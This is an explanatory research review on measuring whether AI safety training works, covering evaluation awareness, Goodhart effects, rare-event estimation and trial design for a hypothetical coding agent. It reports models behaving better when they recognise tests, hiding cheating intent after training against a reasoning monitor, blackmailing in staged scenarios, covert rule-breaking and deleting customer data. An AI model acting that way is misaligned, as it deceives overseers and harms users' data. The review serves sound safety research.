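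Some misbehaviour, such as calculator hacking or deleting a customer's data, involves tools, so tests of coding agents need especially realistic simulations. To check the realism of OpenAI's simulated tools, Williams and colleagues showed a model pairs of real and simulated coding sessions and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the tool simulator had access to the original code and past tool results, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, though this is an easier test than forecasting the behaviour of a new model.

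The simulation is also limited by its size. With about 700,000 conversations, the team expected to reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 1 of 35,000 replies. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest using a method like importance sampling, which samples risky conversations more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. But this would not help if a new model's abilities lead to failures that old conversations never trigger.

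In a simulation of the invented coding agent with 700,000 tasks per arm, the company would expect about 70 deletions from the old agent and 35 from the new one, enough to detect the difference. But a 21-fold error in only one arm would easily hide that difference.

Outside testers can use the method with public conversations, but their predictions are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, they correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own data.

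The failure rates measured after release in this study also come from a grader's labels. If the grader misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast will match the outcome and both will be too low. The labels also don't show whether a harmful reply harmed anyone.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

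| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the session as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the model | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The first measure shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not have been thinking about being tested during the session. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, which strongly supports testing with real conversations.

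Replaying real tasks may hide the test less well from newer models. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so the gap with them may partly reflect differences between models. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but the models may have recognised the test without writing it down.

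In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness.

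Anthropic has reported a similar trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looked for awareness inside the model and found that it appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the companies used different tests and definitions. They may also be too low, because Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

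The most important question for a safety trial is how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test in that earlier model, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors. In a later experiment, described in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, the same model never blackmailed a manager in a staged scenario, but it sometimes did after researchers switched off its internal representations of "fake" and "fictional". A model can therefore pass a test without any failures because it knows that the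 situation is not real.

Awareness of being tested distorts a comparison most when it affects one arm more than the other. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line labelling it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
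| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The newer model cheats less whether or not the models are aware of the test, but the improvement looks more than twice as large when they are. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. Still, a developer could run the same check on any intervention, particularly one whose training might raise evaluation awareness.

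### What most benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger known problems, and only two look for problems that nobody had foreseen. Calculator hacking was not on OpenAI's list when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that replaying ordinary conversations and automatically searching the simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. Prompts written for known risks can miss such problems.

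The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) score safety mainly or entirely as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass-or-fail test of the coding agent would count a lost temporary file and a wiped database as one failure each, so preventing the lost files could greatly improve the score even if the agent wiped databases just as often.

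Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable in general. If a company gives its agent safety training and also moves to a stronger base model, a better score does not show that the training worked. The company would have to test the stronger model with and without the training.

### Which surrogates have passed a check against real outcomes

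The evidence is strongest for tests that replay chat conversations. These tests predicted the direction of large changes well, but they forecast rates no more accurately overall than the last release's rates did. In the same study, challenging prompts predicted the direction of large changes only slightly better than chance. For replayed coding sessions, the published check covers a model replaying its own traffic.

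The studies using simulated workplaces, the hacking tests and the proxy tasks don't compare their results with what happened after release. Flags on written reasoning have been only partly checked against later behaviour. Williams and colleagues used these flags to help define some of the misbehaviour they forecast, so their study shows that flags before release can predict flags afterwards, but not that either captures what the model intended.

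Even for chat, the evidence comes from three changes of model at one company, which is far too few to establish trial-level surrogacy. Each change also involved much more than one safety intervention.

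## What happens when an intervention is trained or selected on the surrogate?

Developers also use surrogates to select and train interventions. A company might try 20 versions of its safety training and keep the one whose agent attempts the fewest deletions on a dummy server. It might also penalise the agent for each attempt during training. In both cases the agent will probably attempt fewer deletions on the dummy server, but it may not have become much safer.

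*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Choosing the best of 20 interventions

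*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because picking the highest score on an imperfect measure also tends to pick errors that inflate the score. In the simplest model, the measured benefit M of an intervention is its true benefit G plus independent noise.

Suppose the company tests 20 interventions. Their true benefits follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has the same spread. Half the variance of M is then noise, and M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.87 on average, so the winner's expected measured gain is 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true gain, which in this case is

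E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(noise)].

The fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true gain is 1.32. If one standard deviation corresponds to a 10% cut in deletions, the winning intervention appears to prevent 26% of deletions but prevents about 13%. Selecting on the surrogate was still worthwhile, because a randomly picked intervention would have an expected gain of zero. With 200 interventions, the expected measured gain rises to 3.88 and the true gain to 1.94, so a wider search finds a better intervention, but the overestimate of its benefit also grows.

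Testing the winner again removes only part of the exaggeration. Suppose half the noise variance comes from the limited number of test tasks, and the other half from the dummy server consistently making some interventions look better than they are. A second test with new tasks on the same server would then give an expected gain of 1.98, still well above 1.32.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. But to calculate it, the company needs to know how much of the variance is noise, which requires past interventions with known effects on the real failure.

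### When a wider search makes the result worse

If the noise follows a bell curve, a higher measured gain always means a higher expected true gain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. When large discrepancies are common enough, further optimisation becomes useless (a *weak* Goodhart's law) or harmful (a *strong* one), because the highest-scoring models are increasingly those with the largest discrepancies (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025).

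For example, suppose 1 in 100 interventions teaches the agent to recognise the dummy server and attempt no deletions there. Such an intervention always wins the comparison. Suppose it also makes the agent one standard deviation worse in live use.

| Interventions tried | Chance that at least one games the test | Winner's expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 87% | −0.61 |

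The company would do better to try 20 interventions than 200. Even if the gaming had no effect on live use, the expected gain would be 1.08 with 20 interventions and 0.26 with 200, so the wider search would still be worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant's *extremal* Goodhart covers cases where a measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extreme values. An agent that asks for confirmation before one risky command in ten will probably lose less data than one that never asks. If training rewards every request, the agent may ask before each command, and users may start to approve all the requests without reading them. Data on occasional requests would not have predicted this.

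In *causal* Goodhart, the developer's intervention breaks the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose agents that often write "I should check with the user first" delete less data, because careful agents tend to write that sentence. The developer then inserts it into thousands of training examples. The agent learns to write the sentence more often but may be no more careful, because the sentence was a result of caution and didn't cause it.

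*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from the developer's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, which they consider historically doubtful, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A coding agent penalised for using delete commands might overwrite files instead, if that helps it finish its tasks. A model with its own goals could also behave well in every test it recognises and wait until after release to pursue those goals.

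The mechanisms often occur together, and the same symptom can fit several of them. If attempted deletions fall but real losses don't, the company may have picked a lucky result, trained the agent to hide its attempts or pushed it into unfamiliar behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) therefore argues that assigning a failure to one of the four categories requires evidence of the mechanism itself.

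### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true result changes as optimisation continues. They studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They then used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

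They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

The researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in the gold score closely followed

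R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best of about 150 answers would give the largest true gain, 1.0. The best of 60,000 would give 0.66, and the best of 24 million would be no better than a random answer. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

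Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would never make that score fall. They did not expect adversarial effects from models this weak and warn that the curves may not hold for more capable models.

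*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of true quality, the reinforcement-learning formula again fitted well. A correction that discouraged long answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

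√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed the predicted curve closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99).

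In all these experiments, the true goal was average answer quality, as scored by a model. Rare failures could start to become more common long before that average peaks.

### When optimising a proxy helps

The curves also support a more favourable view of proxies, since the true score improved over a long stretch before it declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise notes that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training.

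In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when optimising a proxy does harm. Neth uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy ignores some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Optimising for long enough drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still used for those features could raise the proxy instead.

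We can apply one of Neth's numerical examples to the coding agent. Let x be the agent's safety in situations the tests cover and y its safety in all others. Both must be at least zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True safety is x + y, but the company trains only on x.

| Stage | x | y | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
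| Gain cancelled out | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the company stops at the second stage, it gets close to the best possible value of 6.64, while continuing to the end leaves the agent less safe than before training. But an agent that starts with x and y both at 2 has a true safety of 4, so even unlimited optimisation leaves it slightly safer than it was at the start.

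Neth uses two conditions to separate these cases. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state has at least one ignored feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under the stronger *Actual Balance*, some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth stresses that these results concern the long run and do not establish when the decline begins.

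Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that, under their assumptions, an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that these gaps in evaluation grow with the number of tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects of quality to check and 20 tools give at least 210. But their main theorem compares the agent with the best possible use of its effort, so it doesn't show that training leaves the agent worse than it was before.

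*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) does make that claim about some safety training, and cites a test involving account deletion in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than its base model. The paper also points out that a test that records only whether an agent refuses or complies doesn't measure whether the agent stayed within its authority, so an agent could pass and still delete a folder nobody had told it to touch.

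Limiting an agent's abilities can also keep a proxy useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls this "Goldilocks' law". In its model, an agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, but can improve on the present situation if its abilities are sufficiently constrained.

A proxy is safer to optimise if changing it changes the real outcome. For example, removing an agent's permission to delete certain folders blocks attempts that could have destroyed data, so further restrictions should help, at least until they stop the agent from making backups.

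### Training against monitors and tests

In 2025, OpenAI tested the effect of training a model against a monitor of its reasoning. The model was learning to solve coding tasks and sometimes cheated. A second model read its written reasoning and caught much of the cheating, because the reasoning often stated the intention to cheat. When OpenAI penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, heavy training taught the model to hide its intention while it continued to cheat, so the number of flags was no longer a useful surrogate for cheating.

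Also in 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user, by teaching them to reason about a written set of principles before acting. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests unlike the training tasks. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. When the researchers made a model more convinced that it was in a test, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less convinced, it took more. So some of the improvement may have come from evaluation awareness, though the experiment does not show how much.

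In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks used in real training, then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites this kind of result as a reason to doubt that good behaviour learned in chat carries over to agents, and notes that the usual size of the gap between chat and agent behaviour is still unclear.

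Chat training sometimes carries over to agentic tasks. *SIGMA* (2026) trained models only on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, and they also became safer in agentic tests. This depended on combining two rewards, one based on a written specification of good behaviour and the other on a scoring rubric. The specification reward alone increased harm on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. The rubric reward alone reduced harm on AgentHarm but did not help on a test of agents facing ethical dilemmas.

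Safety gains can also survive later training for another goal. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. The agents kept 84% of the safety gain after the second stage, which the researchers had expected to undo most of it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training that closely resembled the tests with training that was very different from them. The tests tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

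| Training data | Size (tokens) | Average misbehaviour rate in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

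The last two models did about equally well on these tests, but the one trained on advice did better overall in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the tests lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour on measures withheld from training. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

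Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios with temptations like those in the blackmail tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. A developer who ran only the blackmail tests would have missed this difference.

### How to tell improvement from gaming

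A developer can withhold some surrogates from both training and the choice between interventions. If the agent attempts fewer deletions on a withheld set of tasks as well as on the dummy server used in training, the developer has better evidence that the agent has changed in general. The withheld tasks should be very different from the training tasks, or the agent may recognise both in the same way.

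Withheld measures can leak into training by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two other models. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random samples of what the reward function receives. If the samples are independent, this check would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes, but it would have only about a 1% chance of revealing one that affects 0.01%. An earlier error at Anthropic was even rarer.

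Selecting on a withheld test can also make it less informative. If the company rejects 19 agents because they fail the test and releases the twentieth, it has chosen the best of 20 on that test. Kutasov and colleagues describe revising their training until results improve on a test outside the training data, so selection may also account for some of the reported improvement. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping one measure for a single final check, but reusing that measure for the next decision loses some of the protection.

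Another check uses a measure that works by a different mechanism from the one used in training. After training against a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, the company could compare the files on the server before and after each task. If the agent had only learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and still deleted files, the comparison would show it. This comparison would miss leaked data. If it takes place in the same simulation as the training, an agent that recognises the simulation could also do well on both measures. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their experiment, where the proxy and the gold standard were both reward models and may have made related errors.

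In this invented example, the company can also vary the amount of training and plot the surrogate against recoverable deletions in live use, which are harder to measure.

| Training steps | Attempts per 1,000 dummy tasks | Recoverable deletions per 100,000 live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 52 |
| 200 | 12 | 40 |
| 800 | 0 | 65 |

Both measures fall by about half in the first 100 steps, which suggests a real improvement. Between 200 and 800 steps, the surrogate keeps improving while live deletions increase, so the company should prefer the version trained for 200 steps. Neth discusses a similar strategy of stopping when true value starts to fall, but notes that the decline may be delayed or have another cause.

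Dose-response curves also require many live tasks. To distinguish 40 from 65 deletions per 100,000 with 80% power, the company would need about 130,000 tasks for each version. A test of lightly trained versions cannot rule out a sudden change with more training, and permanent losses may start to rise before recoverable deletions do.

The last check controls for evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in 1% of those it does. Training raises the share it recognises from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, although the agent is no safer when it believes a task is real. Comparing the agent before and after training only on unrecognised tests would show a rate of 10% both times.

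This comparison works only if the company can tell which tests the agent recognised. The tests that the trained agent still fails to recognise may also be unusual, which would make the comparison unfair. Researchers can avoid this by directly changing the agent's belief about whether it is being tested, as peralice did with an added line and Anthropic did by suppressing internal signals. But the added line can change behaviour for other reasons, and the suppression may damage the agent's judgement as well as its awareness. Redwood Research also warns that training on staged temptations may make a model better at recognising tests, so a developer who trains this way should repeat the awareness check afterwards.

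## How should a trial be designed when the decisive event cannot be observed?

Suppose the company's old coding agent is in service and permanently destroys data in 10 of every 100,000 tasks. All the known losses involve users who give it full access to their machines, and these users send 1% of tasks. The company wants to know whether the safety-trained agent is better, but it is not allowed to let a customer lose data to find out. Before running anything, it writes down the following plan.

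| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target endpoint | Loss of production data that the customer had not agreed to delete and cannot restore within 30 days |
| Arms | Old and new agent, with the same instructions, permissions and backups that customers have |
| Input distribution | Last month's customer tasks, drawn at random: 10,000 from full-access users and 300,000 from everyone else, each given to both agents |
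| Surrogate | The same loss in a simulated copy of the customer's system, including its backups |
| Grader | A program that compares stored files before and after each task, with people reading every flagged case |
| Estimator | Direct counts, weighted by each group's share of tasks, with multilevel splitting as a second estimate |
| Smallest effect worth detecting | A halving, from 10 to 5 losses per 100,000 tasks |

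If training halved the loss rate, 10,000 full-access tasks per arm should produce about 100 losses from the old agent and 50 from the new one, and the company would have a 98% chance of detecting the difference. The company runs the ordinary tasks to find new kinds of failure.

The trial arms include permissions and backups because the damage depends on them as well as on the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) bases a procedure for approving AI systems on this dependence. The procedure, which nobody has yet tested in practice, classes any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if a safeguard makes it unlikely.

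The company also lists the results that would count against the new agent:

- The 95% interval for the ratio of the two loss rates includes 1.
- The new agent loses data in two or more ordinary tasks.
- The improvement shrinks by more than half on tasks that the agent does not recognise as tests, or on a surrogate withheld from training.
- The second estimate of the new agent's loss rate is more than three times the first.

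Other limits would also be defensible, but the company has to choose them before it sees the results.

### Choosing an estimator

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that is useful when a developer may want to change the definition of failure later. The method starts many answers from the original model with equal weights. At intervals it sorts the unfinished answers into groups by the model's internal activations or a severity score. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure, and it is unbiased however the groups are formed.

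One test of this method used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The average of 40 runs came within 1% of the reference rate, but this was partly luck, since the reference rate was based on only about 13 toxic stories. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate being estimated.

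The main advantage of the weighted runs guided by activations appeared when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Those runs estimated the new rate to within about 2% on average, while two methods that had concentrated their samples on the old definition underestimated it by about 60%. A company that used importance sampling to count deletions should therefore draw new samples if it later decides to count overwritten files too.

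| Estimator | Access needed | Source of chance covered | Lowest rate checked | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Depends only on the number of rollouts | Finds no failures in either arm |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Token probabilities and an altered copy | Outputs for a fixed input | About 10⁻⁴ for harmful answers, 10⁻⁹ for single tokens | Far too low if the copy rarely produces one kind of failure |
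| Subset simulation on prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Inputs and outputs | Inputs | Matched direct counts in four settings, with no check at much lower rates | Misses routes to failure that are absent from early samples |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | Inputs | 10⁻⁹, for single tokens in models with up to four layers | May count activations that no text produces |
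| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations or a severity score | Outputs for a fixed input | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, in a small story-writing model | Varies widely from run to run |
| Extrapolation from a less safe model (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions | Outputs for a fixed input | A few in 100,000, for short code | Wrong if the line bends or the remaining failures are of a different kind |
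| Forecast from the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Each query's elicitation probability | Inputs and outputs | Up to 90,000 queries | Misses rare kinds of query; worst-query forecasts off by a factor of about 50 on average |

The company can rely on direct counts because it knows where the old agent's failures are concentrated. It prefers multilevel splitting to importance sampling for the second estimate because importance sampling's weights become unstable over long sessions.

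### Calibration on known answers

Before the trial, the company can test the whole procedure on agents whose failure rates it knows. One team takes two copies of the old agent and adds a rule to each that triggers a destructive script at random, on 1 in 10,000 tasks for one copy and 1 in 20,000 for the other. A second team, which does not know the rates, simulates the tasks, grades them, estimates the rates and recommends one of the two agents.

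Some pairs should have equal rates, and in others the supposedly safer agent should be worse. If the second team approves none of 59 harmful interventions, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that the procedure would approve fewer than 5% of similar interventions.

A rule of this kind gives an exact failure rate, but the failure comes without warning, so splitting may perform worse than it would on real failures. Training the failure into the model is more realistic, but then the company has to measure the rate by counting failures.

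The company can also calibrate its estimators on real failures that are common enough to count. If the agent edits a wrong file in 1 of 200 tasks, 100,000 simulated tasks contain about 500 such failures, enough to measure the rate to within a few percent. The company then gives each estimator only 1,000 rollouts and compares its estimate with the measured rate.

Parulekar and Liu describe a family of penalties for scoring such comparisons. If q is the true rate and p the estimate, one of them is

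ln(p/q) + q/p − 1.

The penalty is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, which suits a developer who fears missed failures more than false alarms. An estimate of zero would be penalized infinitely, but a small added constant keeps the penalty finite.

The company may have to search for real failures to calibrate on. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) sampled five answers from a small open model to each of 5,694 prompts. For 4,923 prompts, none of the five answers failed, but 790 of these prompts produced at least one failure in a separate run of 150 answers per prompt. A program trained on the five-answer results ranked the 4,923 prompts by risk, and the top tenth contained a quarter of the 790. This ranking helps find failures, but the failure rate on the chosen prompts does not apply to all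 prompts.

Calibration also has to include grading. Their grader matched a human's judgment on 80% of 200 answers and caught 76% of the failures the human had marked. That may be accurate enough for a search, but a trial comparing rare failures needs far fewer false alarms.

The general argument for such testbeds is that developers can more easily measure how well their safety tools work than how safe a particular system is. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before launch.

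The main objection is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. On one benchmark of hidden backdoors, programs did well by searching for simple triggers, because most of the planted triggers were simple. Results from Reichherzer and colleagues also support the objection. When each failure could take only one form, their reweighted estimates typically differed from the direct counts by a factor of about 1.6, after allowing for average bias. The factor was about 6 when failures could take several forms, so a company that calibrated only on single-form failures would have trusted the method too much.

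Using varied failures, including some copied from incident reports, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Calibration is therefore better at ruling out a bad procedure than at proving a good one. The company should not use a procedure that misses planted failures, but catching them shows only how the procedure performs on failures of that kind.

### When two methods disagree

Agreement between two estimates is good evidence only if the methods would go wrong for different reasons. In the task on starting values for encryption, the reweighted estimate of Reichherzer and colleagues was 77 times too low. A second importance-sampling estimate, from a proposal chosen in a different way, was about 60 times too low. The two agreed closely because neither sample contained the kinds of failure that mattered.

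Different methods of estimating the probability of a rare event can disagree extremely. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) compares its method with an extrapolation from exaggerated inputs on the same accident model. The extrapolation gave a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴¹, quite different from the paper's result. This comparison was not possible for a simulated aircraft in turbulence, because exaggerated disturbances can easily destabilise the aircraft's control loop. Long agent sessions may pose a similar problem, since an exaggerated action at one step changes everything that follows.

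Suppose splitting gives 5 losses per 100,000 for the new agent and another method gives 0.5. Averaging them would hide that at least one method has failed. The company should report both figures with the assumption behind each, and use the higher one until it knows which is wrong. A direct test can often distinguish between them. In 60,000 ordinary rollouts, the chance of seeing no losses is 5% if the higher figure is right and 74% if the lower one is. If the company cannot run that test, it should record the result as unresolved, which under Srivastava's rules never counts as safe.

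### From the results to a decision

Suppose the trial goes as the company hoped. The old agent loses data in 100 of the 10,000 full-access tasks and the new one in 50, and neither loses any in the ordinary tasks. Training therefore cut simulated losses by half, and the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 30% to 65%. The other checks also turn out well.

The company then calculates an upper bound on the new agent's overall loss rate. It bounds each group's contribution with 97.5% confidence so that the sum of the two bounds holds with at least 95% confidence. The full-access tasks contribute at most 6.6 losses per 100,000 tasks and the ordinary ones at most 1.2, so the overall bound is 7.8. The best single estimate of the overall rate is 5 losses per 100,000 tasks.

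When a loss is irreversible, there are good reasons to base the decision on the upper bound rather than the estimate. If the company relies on the estimate to release the agent and the estimate is too low, it cannot undo the damage, whereas it can usually correct an unnecessary delay.

The bound also has to cover total exposure. A bound of 7.8 losses per 100,000 tasks means up to 78 losses over a million tasks. Exposure also adds up across versions. If a company releases twelve versions a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 11%.

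This bound covers only sampling error in the simulation. If the simulation understates both agents' losses by the same factor, the new agent is still better. But if it understates only the new agent's losses, by a factor of two, the whole benefit disappears.

A staged release can reveal such an error before the company commits to the new agent. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent's live rate is 5 deletions per 100,000 tasks, and a 10% chance that the simulation missed a route to failure that raises the rate to 100. It first gives the agent 20,000 live tasks from customers whose backups the agent cannot reach, so that every deletion is recoverable. The agent should cause about one deletion at the lower rate and about 20 at the higher rate. If the company withdraws the agent after six deletions, its chance of making the wrong choice is below 1 in 1,000 at either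 rate.

| Choice for the next million tasks | Most likely number of losses | Expected number of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old agent | 100 | 100 |
| Release the new agent at once | 50 | 145 |
| Run the recoverable stage, then release or withdraw | 50 | 55 |

Immediate release is best in the most likely case, but it is the worst choice on average because the new agent has a small chance of being bad. If the old agent handles 100,000 other tasks during the first stage, it will probably cause about five more losses than a good new agent would have. The delay is still clearly worth it here. It would achieve nothing if the missed route existed only where the agent controls the backups, so customers who give it that control should get the new agent last and with fewer permissions at first.

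A rule based on upper bounds can also block a useful system indefinitely. Even if an agent has no failures in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so if the company can't run enough trials to bring that bound below the limit, no agent will pass, however safe it is. Each retrained version also has to start testing again, and the old agent continues to destroy data in the meantime.

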